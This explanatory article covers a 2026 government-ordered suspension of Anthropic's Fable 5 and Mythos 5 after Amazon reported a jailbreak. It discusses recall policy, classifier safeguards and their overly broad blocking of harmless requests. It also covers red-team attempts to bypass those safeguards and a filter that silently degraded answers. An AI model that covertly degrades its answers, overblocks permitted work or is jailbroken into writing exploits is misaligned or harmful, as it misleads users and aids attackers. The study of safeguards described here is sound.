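# Government-ordered recalls of AI models and the safety case for restricting capabilities

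## What a model recall is, and when it would serve safety

AI developers and governments sometimes withdraw an advanced model from people who already use it because they fear it could help someone carry out a serious attack. On 12 June 2026, after a report that users could get past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to switch off that model and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. Depending on the circumstances, such a shutdown can make people safer or leave them more exposed than before.

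### Recalls, suspensions and restrictions

A recall takes a model out of use, permanently or temporarily, after people have begun to use it. A suspension is a recall meant to last only until a check or fix is complete. Both sides described the June shutdown as a suspension. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to work on restoring access as soon as possible. A day later, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

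A capability restriction is milder than a recall. It uses training, filtering or limits on access to keep some or all users from a dangerous ability of a model, and leaves the rest of the model running. The two models in the June case resulted from such a restriction. Anthropic explained at their launch on 9 June that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, while a small group of vetted security organisations got Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted.

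The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes a recall from a withdrawal, and the European Commission's *Article 3* gives both definitions. A recall is any measure meant to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers (roughly, the organisations and professionals who use it) already have it. A withdrawal stops a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A later amendment to *Article 3* did not change either definition. The June shutdown looks like a recall in these terms, but both definitions concern AI systems, and the Act treats general-purpose models separately. Other companies can build such a model into many systems of their own, so switching it off may disable all of those systems at once.

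Anthropic can easily switch off its models because it hosts them. They run on computers the company or its cloud partners control, and customers reach them over the internet. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that the government's letter arrived at about 5:30 in the evening and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10. A recall of a hosted model reaches every user the same night, including those who depend on it, whereas a carmaker has to wait for owners to bring their cars in, and some never do. The maker of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, cannot switch off other people's copies.

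Thinking about how to use that switch goes back at least to 2023. At a US Senate hearing that year the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed the need for a way to recall dangerous models from the market. Soon afterwards O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, observed that very little public work dealt with what to do about a dangerous model after its release, and sorted the options into five kinds:

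1. User-based restrictions: block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list.
2. Access frequency limits: cap the number of prompts, automated calls, users or applications.
3. Capability or feature restrictions: filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text a model can handle at once, stop users from retraining it, or try to train a dangerous ability out of it.
4. Use case restrictions: forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from outside tools.
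5. Shutdown: pull the model from the market, power down the machines it runs on, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent reviewer approves.

Developers can combine these options. O'Brien and colleagues wanted them to have targeted ones because shutdown is the option most likely to hurt the people who rely on a model. They mention two early shutdowns, of Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and of Meta's science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. They expected companies to become less willing to pull a model as more products depended on it, and worried that a company that pulled one out of caution would lose customers to less careful rivals.

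They also worked through an imagined emergency that broadly resembles June 2026. A company offers a powerful model behind filters. Outsiders use a rival model, whose parameters have leaked, to devise prompts that defeat the filters, and the company cannot patch the holes as fast as people find them. Dangerous information starts to come out, including a way to make rabies spread through the air. The company removes the model for everyone, including approved customers, because attackers could break into their accounts. Then it trains new filters against the leaked model, tests them, possibly with outside help, and restores service. The company recalls the model because dangerous information is already getting out and patching has failed. Where neither is true, or nobody knows whether they are, a recall needs some other justification. There is also little settled practice to follow. Reuel, Bucknall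 and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, still counted deployment corrections among the field's open technical problems.

### Jailbreaks and marginal risk

Much of the protection around Fable 5 comes from safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. When one of them flags a request about hacking, for instance, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers also block a good deal of harmless work by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets the classifiers to block even requests that are probably innocent, so a request has to look clearly safe to pass. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

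A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. If that behaviour lies inside the safety margin, meaning it is harmless but blocked out of caution, Anthropic classes the jailbreak as minor. If the behaviour is harmful, the company typically rates the severity as low to moderate, since an attacker can do only that one thing. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. An attacker with one for hacking could use the model to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, and carry out the later stages of an attack. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently build a model free of jailbreaks. It said in its June statement that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that somebody will probably find universal ones eventually.

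How much this matters also depends on what attackers can already do. Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what attackers could do with other available tools. Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to point out a real software flaw, and a free model points out the same flaw without a jailbreak. The safeguard failed, but the attacker is no better off. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks measures the same thing with its first criterion, "capability gain", which is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.

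A model's marginal risk shrinks as other models catch up. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), wrote that people should assume, for planning purposes, that other frontier models are at most a few months behind Anthropic's and open-source ones less than a year. If that is roughly right, a recall can at most delay attackers by some months. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier (2026) went further, concluding that the government's action would not help at all because the problem is the general rise of AI capabilities and not any one model. That seems hasty. A few months for defenders to fix their software may be worth having, provided they still have good tools for the work.

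### The argument for a recall and its missing premise

The case for shutting down a model like Fable 5 goes roughly like this:

1. The developer judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards.
2. Someone has found a way past the safeguards.
3. So the model should come out of use, at least until the safeguards hold again.

Anthropic's own launch announcement warned that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities, in cybersecurity among other areas, to cause serious damage. Sacks based his argument on this risk. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the bypass defeated the guardrails that separate the public model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and he thought it hard to call a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious.

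The conclusion follows only if the bypass also brings back the danger that justified the restriction, a premise that usually goes unstated. Without that premise, any bypass would trigger a recall, and since every public model has narrow jailbreaks, every public model would be recalled. Anthropic objected that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* that only a fully useless model is fully safe, so the severity of each bypass has to be judged.

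The administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the premise held in June. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the administration said that researchers at Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no such abilities and allowed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The argument for a recall holds if the administration was right, but fails at the unstated step if Anthropic was.

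A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's essay made a decent reply to Anthropic. The reader granted that the demonstration was harmless but thought this beside the point. The filter presumably cannot distinguish an old, trivial software flaw from a new, grave one, so a trick that gets the model to find the trivial flaw might also get it to find the grave one. Another commenter doubted that an attacker needs a universal jailbreak, since the attacker could use several narrow ones and switch whenever one stopped working.

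The classifiers are supposed to sort requests by the kind of task, allowing those that look safe and blocking others, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. A technique that gets one low-risk kind of task past them may therefore unlock nothing worse, which supports Anthropic's position. But looking for flaws in a program is the same kind of task whether the flaws are trivial or not. The fact that other models could find the flaws in the demonstration is good evidence about those flaws but weaker evidence about the technique. Testing the technique requires trying it on harder targets, where the strong model succeeds and the weaker ones fail.

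The opposing argument is that most users of a public model pose no threat, and a recall takes it away from them too. Some of these users are security teams, who use the models to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers can exploit them. Within days of the shutdown, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, argued in an open letter that the move hurt defenders more than attackers, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed the letter by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders are hurt more because they follow policy and attackers do not. Katie Moussouris, founder of the firm Luta Security, argued that defence improves when defenders find the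 same bugs as attackers and fix them faster, and called for defenders to get both models back.

The signatories also said that the issue Amazon had flagged exists across other leading models, which is hard to square with the rest of their letter. If so, the recall denied attackers very little, but defenders could also use those other models for the same routine work. The loss was more one-sided for Mythos 5, because its vetted users lost abilities that no other model offered. Attackers had never had those abilities, provided the safeguards on Fable 5 held.

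### An example with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how the two arguments trade off. Suppose a recall does 12 units of harm a week to users and defenders and stops all harm from the bypass. Leaving the model on adds 2 units of expected harm a week if the bypass is narrow and 300 if it is universal.

At first nobody knows whether the bypass is universal. If the chance that it is universal is *q*, the expected loss from leaving the model on is 2(1 − *q*) + 300*q*, or 2 + 298*q*, units a week. This equals the 12 units lost in a recall when *q* is 10/298, about 3.4%. Above that, suspending the model has the lower expected loss. The threshold is low because a universal bypass would do much more harm than the downtime. An official who has just heard of a bypass and cannot tell how far it reaches might well put the chance higher.

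The evidence on Fable 5 would not have ruled that out. At launch, Anthropic reported that outsiders invited to attack the safeguards had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had made progress towards one in a brief trial.

Marginal risk affects the 300, which is the harm that a universal bypass adds. If attackers could get nine-tenths of the same help from another model, that harm would fall to 30, and the break-even chance would rise from 3.4% to about 36%.

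Now suppose the developer builds a new filter that blocks 99% of the bypass and costs users 1 unit a week in harmless requests refused. The weekly costs, in the same invented units, become:

| | If the bypass is narrow | If the bypass is universal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model on unchanged | 2 | 300 |
| Recall it | 12 | 12 |
| Leave it on with the new filter | 1.02 | 4 |

With the filter available, a recall is the worse option in both columns, so the decision no longer depends on *q*. The figures loosely follow what happened. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests in ordinary coding work. Such a filter disrupts legitimate work, even if less than a shutdown does, and some of that work is done by defenders. Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in their way.

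The result depends on how good the filter is. In the universal case, it has to stop more than about 96% of the bypass to beat a recall. At 90%, the weekly loss is 31 units, and the model should stay off. A filter trained on one reported technique may do very well against that technique and much worse against variations on it, so it should be judged by the share it blocks when skilled people are trying to get round it.

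A short suspension therefore needs different evidence from a long one. Suppose officials start with a 5% chance that the bypass is universal. Leaving the model on for the first week would do about 17 units of harm, while suspending it would do 12. Testers then try the technique on other tasks, it mostly fails, and the chance drops to 1%. Suspending the model for a second week would again do 12 units of harm but prevent only 5. A credible report, along with real uncertainty about how far the bypass reaches, can be enough for the first few days. Keeping a model off for months requires positive evidence that the bypass is broad, that attackers cannot get similar help elsewhere, and that no available filter stops it well enough.

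The example omits several things that could change the answer. Its weekly cost for downtime omits the lasting losses from customers who will move their work to another supplier or stop trusting that any model will still be available next month. It also omits how seeing a recall would affect other developers. A commenter on *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* pointed out that a company has a reason to test less for dangerous abilities if it expects a recall when it reports them.

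The break-even calculation also treats all harm as reversible. An attacker who used the bypass to find a serious flaw still knows about the flaw after the model is shut down, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid may do permanent damage. This is a reason to suspend a model early, on weaker evidence than the break-even figure requires. But O'Brien and colleagues warned that an abrupt shutdown could itself cause deaths in some industries, so a developer or government that plans to act early also needs to arrange a fallback for those users beforehand.

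## Anthropic's split release: Mythos for a few, Fable for everyone

The restriction behind the June dispute began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to sell to the public. The model was exceptionally good at breaking into software, although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for that. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which help a model exploit flaws as well as fix them.

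### What Mythos Preview could do

An attacker needs a flaw in a program and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never intended, such as give up control of the machine. Earlier Claude models were fairly good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. When Anthropic's testers had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

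The testers also ran both models against about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's best result was one crash at the third step, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten fully patched programs.

Looking for unknown flaws with the model took little skill. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. The model read the code, picked out possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and wrote a report with steps for reproducing the problem. The testers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, and used a final copy to filter out trivial findings. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, they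 found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines over the network. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to produce an exploit overnight and had a complete, working one the next morning.

Anthropic did not expect this to favour attackers permanently. Carlini and colleagues compare the model to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers when they first appeared, but they are now a basic part of defence. The team expected the same of AI models, after a dangerous period in which attackers could gain the advantage if AI companies released models carelessly. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to build the parts of an exploit and then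 join them into a complete attack.

Anthropic withheld the model to give defenders a head start, which only helps if they fix vulnerabilities before someone else releases a similar model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

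In a progress update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that serious. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. This result was considerably worse than that of a smaller check in April, when human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases.

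Publishing a flaw before a fix exists would hand it to attackers. Anthropic's procedure for the open-source flaws has four steps:

1. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw and rates its severity again.
2. They check whether a fix already exists.
3. They send a detailed private report to the people who maintain the software. Some maintainers ask for reports at once, without the checks.
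4. The details become public 90 days after discovery. If a patch comes out before then, they become public about 45 days after the patch instead, so that users have time to update.

For some flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash in the meantime. This is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone can later use it to check that the company already had the document when it published the hash.

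Fixing flaws took much longer than finding them. Of roughly 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers had patched 75. Most of the 90-day window remained, but Anthropic acknowledged that patching was a bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Businesses fixing their own code moved faster, using the weaker, public Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

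Slow patching strengthens the case for withholding the model, because an early public release would have been more dangerous with so many known flaws still open. But it also weakens the case, because many of those flaws would still be open after a head start of a few months.

### One model in two forms

In the same update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like this. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released such a model to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5 and to everyone else, with safeguards, as Fable 5. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

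Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released at launch, gives an idea of how much the safeguards had to block, because its figures for Mythos 5 are for the model without them.

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Find a way to crash a fully patched open-source program | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
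| Turn known Firefox crashes into a working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

The models are fairly close at finding flaws but far apart at exploiting them. The first column shows roughly what the public gets when the safeguards work, because Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The last column shows what the public would get if the safeguards failed completely. The Firefox test overstates the danger to somebody browsing the web, because the testers ran the browser's JavaScript engine without its usual sandbox and other defences.

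### How the classifiers and the safety margin work

Anthropic screens for hacking in two stages. A probe, which is a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. When it finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a second language model trained to screen for hacking. The system uses both results to decide whether to block. After a block in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and a notice tells the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

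To train the second model, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden conversations and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It added attacks generated by its automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because it thinks widespread abuse would depend on them. In one set of exploit-writing tests, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, so the system seems to react to how a conversation develops as well as to the opening request. The security firm 10a Labs had the same impression after spending about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the classifiers.

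Anthropic sorts requests into four bands: clearly harmless, probably harmless, ambiguous and clearly harmful. Looking for vulnerabilities is ambiguous because both defenders and attackers do it. A classifier that blocked only the ambiguous and clearly harmful bands would let some harmful requests through, because it sometimes misjudges requests near the boundary. Anthropic therefore blocks the probably harmless band too, as a safety margin. Most mistakes near the new boundary then involve harmless requests, which is also why Anthropic treats a jailbreak that reaches only into the margin as minor.

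The drawback of the safeguards is that they block a lot of work. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Unless attackers are very common, almost all of those sessions must have been innocent. If the rate were 5% and one session in a thousand belonged to an attacker, even a classifier that caught every attacker would interrupt 49 innocent sessions for each attacker's session it stopped.

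An average also hides how unevenly the filter affects users. Most would rarely notice it, while a security researcher or a biologist might trigger it all day. In biology and chemistry the margin covered almost the whole subject, because Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a short list of weapons-related questions was enough. In one exercise, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 had outperformed all three teams with specialists in the disease being studied. A reporter who asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" was downgraded to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic later narrowed the filter, as described in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*.

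### Testing before launch

The most informative test came from the UK AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic published. The institute attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that made the model answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack, but were still trying when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the time taken, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

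Other testers got less far. A public contest with prizes for jailbreaks drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow successes, both on easier tasks. The "1,000 hours" that Anthropic advertised came from this contest. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because contestants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar classifiers rather than Fable 5, could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's API, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. The firm Trajectory Labs did exploit a Firefox flaw through Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards, after five days of adapting an earlier method to the launch version.

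Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could split a task into small pieces and rewind whenever it hit a block. The attacker completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, but only 5% on Fable 5.

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that researchers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the launch safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's paraphrase of the researchers' view, and its statement leaves unclear whether the first test took place before the launch.

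Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than earlier Claude models, but a skilled team could still get partway through its safeguards in a few days. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts. Beyond that, it relied on detecting and fixing any break quickly, which is partly why it now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days. Amazon reported a bypass that same week, the sort of event this plan was meant to handle.

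### The filter users could not see

Fable 5 also had safeguards against people using it to develop rival frontier models, for example to build the software that trains them. Anthropic was concerned that the model might speed up other developers whose systems would be as risky as Anthropic's but lack comparable safeguards. At first, when these safeguards triggered, Fable 5 gave users worse answers without notifying them.

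Understanding AI reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model "categorically misaligned" if it makes itself less capable without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, however, calls the visible filters on hacking and biology frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated views. After an intense backlash, Anthropic gave way on the evening of 10 June, a day after launch. Requests that trigger the previously hidden filter now go to Opus 4.8, and the user is told.

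Hiding a filter makes it harder for people trying to get round it to tell when they have succeeded. But it also means nobody can be sure whether a bad answer is a mistake or deliberate, and users cannot complain about false alarms they never see. Anthropic gave up little by making the filter visible, because the restricted help still comes from a weaker model.

### Objections to the split

One objection to a split release is that it concentrates power in a few firms. Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's richest technology companies, and they got the strongest hacking model available while smaller firms had to wait for an invitation. The reply is that Anthropic chose partners whose software billions of other people use, so fixing a flaw at Apple or in Linux protects people who never had access to the model. This is a good reply for shared software, but less so for a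 small company with its own code to defend. Such a company could still use Anthropic's weaker public models. Anthropic also decides who gets access, though it has suggested that an independent body might be a better home for the work in the medium term. The objection is harder to answer for the filter on AI development, because that filter restricts Anthropic's own competitors.

Others thought the danger was overstated. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) described a debate over whether Anthropic was hyping a fairly normal step forward. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release details. The disclosure rules explain much of the secrecy, and there were few patches partly because the update came so early.

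Mythos seems to have been better than Anthropic's Opus models, especially at exploiting flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) mentions help from other AI models too, so Mythos was not responsible for the whole increase. Anthropic's own figures show only a moderate lead over Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, which gives Schneier's complaint some support, but a very large lead at exploiting them. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the only model to complete its simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so it does not prove that the model could take down a real plant.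 Still, Anthropic had given exploitation as its main reason for caution, and it seems to have been right about that.

A third group of critics could say that Fable 5 should not have been public at all. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had said no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic admits that it accepted overly broad filters to launch sooner. In its defence, most uses of the model have nothing to do with hacking, and as long as the classifiers work, an attacker gets no more help from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8. Anthropic also argued that other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, but if they were a few months behind, waiting those months would have let maintainers patch more of the flaws already found. The UK institute's unfinished test was also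 a reason to wait, at least until it was done.

Some danger would have remained even if Anthropic had kept Fable 5 private. Anthropic thought a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting at the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the model. Classifiers would not prevent misuse of a stolen model, because the thief could run it without them.

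### Later restrictions

Anthropic kept the approach for later models. On 6 October it opened a larger programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access to models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the usual blocks. Glasswing members moved into the "Specialized Access" tier.

Anthropic went further at the end of November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In June, by contrast, it had launched with filters it knew were too broad and promised to refine them afterwards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

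The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It was moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to work on safeguards, security and related problems, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

Unlike a recall, a pause on new releases lets people keep the models they have built their work around, and they miss only the improvements they would have had. The company may also lose fewer customers than it would through the cautious recalls that O'Brien and colleagues worried about. When Anthropic announced its delay, its shares rose about 7% at the opening of trading, though one morning's share price is weak evidence of what customers will do if the pause lasts.

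## The bypass Amazon reported: what it showed and how it was disclosed

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, reported the bypass that led to the June shutdown. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had put at least $13 billion into the company since 2023. Because Amazon stood to lose money from a shutdown, its warning is somewhat more credible than it would have been from a company that only competed with Anthropic.

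Hosting also gives Amazon a reason to test. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said that a cloud company shares responsibility for the security of the models it runs, and may well test every model this way. He understood that the government's own copies of Anthropic's models also run on Amazon hardware. But Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Politico quoted an unnamed source as saying the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Three days after the shutdown, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was still unclear why Amazon had run the tests.

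### What the researchers found

Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also produced code showing how a flaw could be exploited. Defenders use such code, called a proof of concept, to confirm that a flaw is real and that a patch works, but attackers can use it as a starting point.

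Most of what is publicly known about the experiment comes from Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's paper. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They ran their prompts on Fable 5, Mythos and Opus.

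This is a sensible way to test a filter, because the researchers know the right answers and can check whether the model gives them. But it doesn't measure well what an attacker would gain, because the known flaws were already public and nobody depends on the code with the planted ones.

The accounts differ on how much of the exploit work Fable 5 did. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June Anthropic acknowledged that the model had written one exploit demonstration. Moussouris described a process with several manual steps, in which the researchers turned the model's output into scripts for testing patches. Stamos, who had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, said Amazon got proof-of-concept code for individual flaws. He added that Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do what Mythos does best, which is to search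 a huge program for hours and combine the flaws it finds into a complete attack.

### Who told whom

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass first. Herrera and Nolan describe the notice as prompt, although Kahn could not establish its date. Fable 5 launched on Tuesday 9 June, and the White House heard about the bypass on Thursday 11 June. If Amazon began testing at launch, Anthropic knew about the bypass for at most two days before the White House did.

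During a call with White House officials about another matter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up what his researchers had found. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

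That night Amazon gave officials a report on the bypass, and between Thursday evening and Friday morning at least five other companies also called senior officials, Axios reported. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then called a meeting at the White House, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Both outlets report only that the five companies contacted officials, not whether their own researchers had also found the bypass. Independent findings from all six companies would be much stronger evidence than a finding from Amazon alone.

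Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of what happened on Friday. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving details. Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him during one of them that he was making a bad decision. The export-control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both accounts could be true if officials spent the morning asking for a withdrawal without explaining exactly what they feared, but neither side has published a record of the calls.

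Anthropic complained that evening that the government had given it "only verbal evidence" of a bypass. In the same statement, it said that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It had Amazon's evidence, but its complaint was that the government had put nothing in writing, so it had to guess whether officials were relying on the same report or knew something worse. That made it hard to answer them or decide what to fix.

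### What officials feared, and what they could not know

Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. If the suspicion was well founded, officials had a much better case for acting within hours than the Amazon report alone gave them.

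Administration officials were already uneasy before Amazon called. According to a Washington Post account that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. Fable 5 had not yet launched by then, but the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls.

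Against this background, Anthropic's response on Friday probably sounded complacent. One source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. That criticism has some merit. Anthropic had publicly said that it expected jailbreaks and would fix them quickly. When the first prominent one appeared, it argued that there was little to fix, then built a fix. But nobody can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes. A source close to the company also told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

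Officials could not settle the main technical questions on 12 June. They did not know whether the technique would also work on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic told them that other models could do the same things, but it had the most to lose, and its detailed results came out 18 days later. Signs of an attack using the bypass might have taken weeks to appear. Officials did know that Anthropic considered the unrestricted model dangerous, and that UK government testers had got partway through its safeguards in a few days. An official could reasonably have wanted the model switched off for the weekend on that basis. It is harder to see why the same official would not want the technique tried on a few other models on Friday afternoon, since this takes hours at most.

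There is little later evidence of actual harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of its cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That case was illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers without permission to train another model. The report includes only cases that Anthropic detected and chose to publish, so it doesn't rule out an attack that the company missed.

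### The same flaws on other models

Over the following two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report together with the government, Amazon and other partners, and ran the comparison itself. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had identified. On the exploit demonstration, every model Anthropic tried succeeded:

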